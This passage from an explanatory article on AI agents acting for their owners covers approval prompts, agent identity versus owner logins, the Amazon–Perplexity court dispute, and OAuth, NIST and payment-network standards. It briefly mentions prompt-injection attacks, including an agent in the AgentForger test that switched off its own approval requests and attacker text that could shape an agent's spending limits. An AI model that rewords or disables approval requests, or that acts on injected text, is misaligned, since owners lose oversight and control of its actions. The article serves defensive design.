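| Whether she can undo it | She can delete the reply, but not copies |

The prompt "Allow the assistant to post a reply?" would be accurate, but she would learn almost nothing from it. The fourth and fifth lines reveal the attack, and the software can fill them in only if it tracks where data came from, as FIDES does.

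The approval request also has to reach the owner without passing through the agent. An agent that relays the request could reword it, and one that can change its own settings could switch approval requests off, as happened in the AgentForger test. Muse shows its confirmations in the app itself, according to Vellum.

### Should the agent log in as its owner?

An agent that logs in as its owner can use almost any website right away. But the website can't distinguish the agent from its owner, so it can't give the agent fewer rights or suspend one without the other.

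An agent with its own identity avoids these problems. The site could let it read but not buy, label its posts, or cut it off while the owner stays logged in. One of Microsoft's cloud-management agents normally works under its own identity. If it lacks permission for an operation, it shows the user the details and, if the user approves, uses the user's credentials for that operation without keeping them.

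Some businesses don't want agents, which gives owners and developers a practical reason to prefer that an agent use the owner's login. Axios reports that the restaurant-booking service Resy has said it will delete the account of anyone who uses an automated one. An agent that identifies itself to such a service could get its owner banned.

Amazon blocked Muse from its shop, objecting that Muse did not disclose that it was an agent and alleging that it captured customers' credentials. Meta says that a password typed into Muse's browser goes into Meta's storage, where the model can't read it but the system can use it again. Meta sees this as protection, because the agent never sees the password. From Amazon's side, another company now stores a working password to its customer's account, which contains saved cards and addresses. Both descriptions are accurate, and NebuSec's attack gives some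 support to Amazon's worry about where such passwords end up.

Amazon had already taken Perplexity to court over Comet, whose assistant can shop from inside a customer's account. In March 2026 Maxine Chesney, a federal judge in San Francisco, granted Amazon a preliminary injunction. She found strong evidence that Comet entered accounts with the customers' permission but without Amazon's. The injunction meant she thought Amazon would probably win, but it didn't decide the case. An appeals court soon suspended the order while it considered Perplexity's objections.

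Perplexity and Amazon disagree about whose permission an assistant needs. Perplexity argues that an assistant acting for a customer should have the customer's rights, much as a browser does. The strongest point in its favour is that people already use password managers and screen readers on shopping sites without asking the shop. But Amazon runs the computers, has to deal with fraud and mistaken orders, and can't assess a program that presents itself as a person. Amazon also sells advertising aimed at human shoppers, so it has a commercial interest in keeping agents out as well as a security one.

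If courts side with the shops, agents will need each site's consent as well as the owner's. If shops then refuse every agent that identifies itself, developers will be tempted to disguise theirs, which is the worst outcome for security. Disclosure is likely to spread only where sites treat identified agents better than disguised ones.

### Standards for agents that act for someone

Much of the technical groundwork exists. Since 2020, OAuth, the system behind most "sign in and approve" screens, has included a way to issue a token that identifies both the person whose rights are in use and the program using them. A service that receives such a token can record "the consultant's agent, for the consultant", apply a rule to that combination, and refuse the agent without locking out the person.

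A related method gives a running program a token that proves only the program's identity. Cloudflare explains that the program exchanges this token for a very short-lived access token, and that the operator can cancel the identity when the job ends. The main drawback is that many services don't accept identity tokens, so developers fall back on ordinary API keys.

Several organisations are trying to agree on how agents should use such tools. In February 2026 NIST, the American standards agency, began an initiative on standards for AI agents, and its cybersecurity centre requested comments on a concept paper about agent identity and authorisation. In the paper, the centre looks mainly to existing standards, including OAuth, and asks how they should apply when a program chooses its own steps. The paper is an early document and does not bind shops or developers.

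Payment companies have moved faster because they need to know whom to charge. In Visa's scheme, agents sign their requests to merchants so a shop can tell a recognised shopping agent from an anonymous bot. Mastercard has its own scheme, and the FIDO Alliance, the industry group behind passkeys, set up a working group on agent authentication in April. Microsoft (2026) is building identity and containment for agents into Windows, which could eventually give an agent on a home computer its own limited account by default.

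The extent of the permission is the hardest part to standardise. A token can easily record that an agent may spend up to $100 at one shop before Friday. But a service can't enforce "Buy my mother something she'd like" until the owner or a model translates it into limits of that sort. If a model does this after reading a stranger's text, an attacker may be able to influence the limits through that text.

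Even a perfect identity system would not prevent prompt injection, and it would not have protected Grok's wallet. A service can use such a system to verify which agent is making a request and for whom, but not whether the idea came from the owner or from a comment the agent had just read. The service therefore still has to limit what the agent may do.
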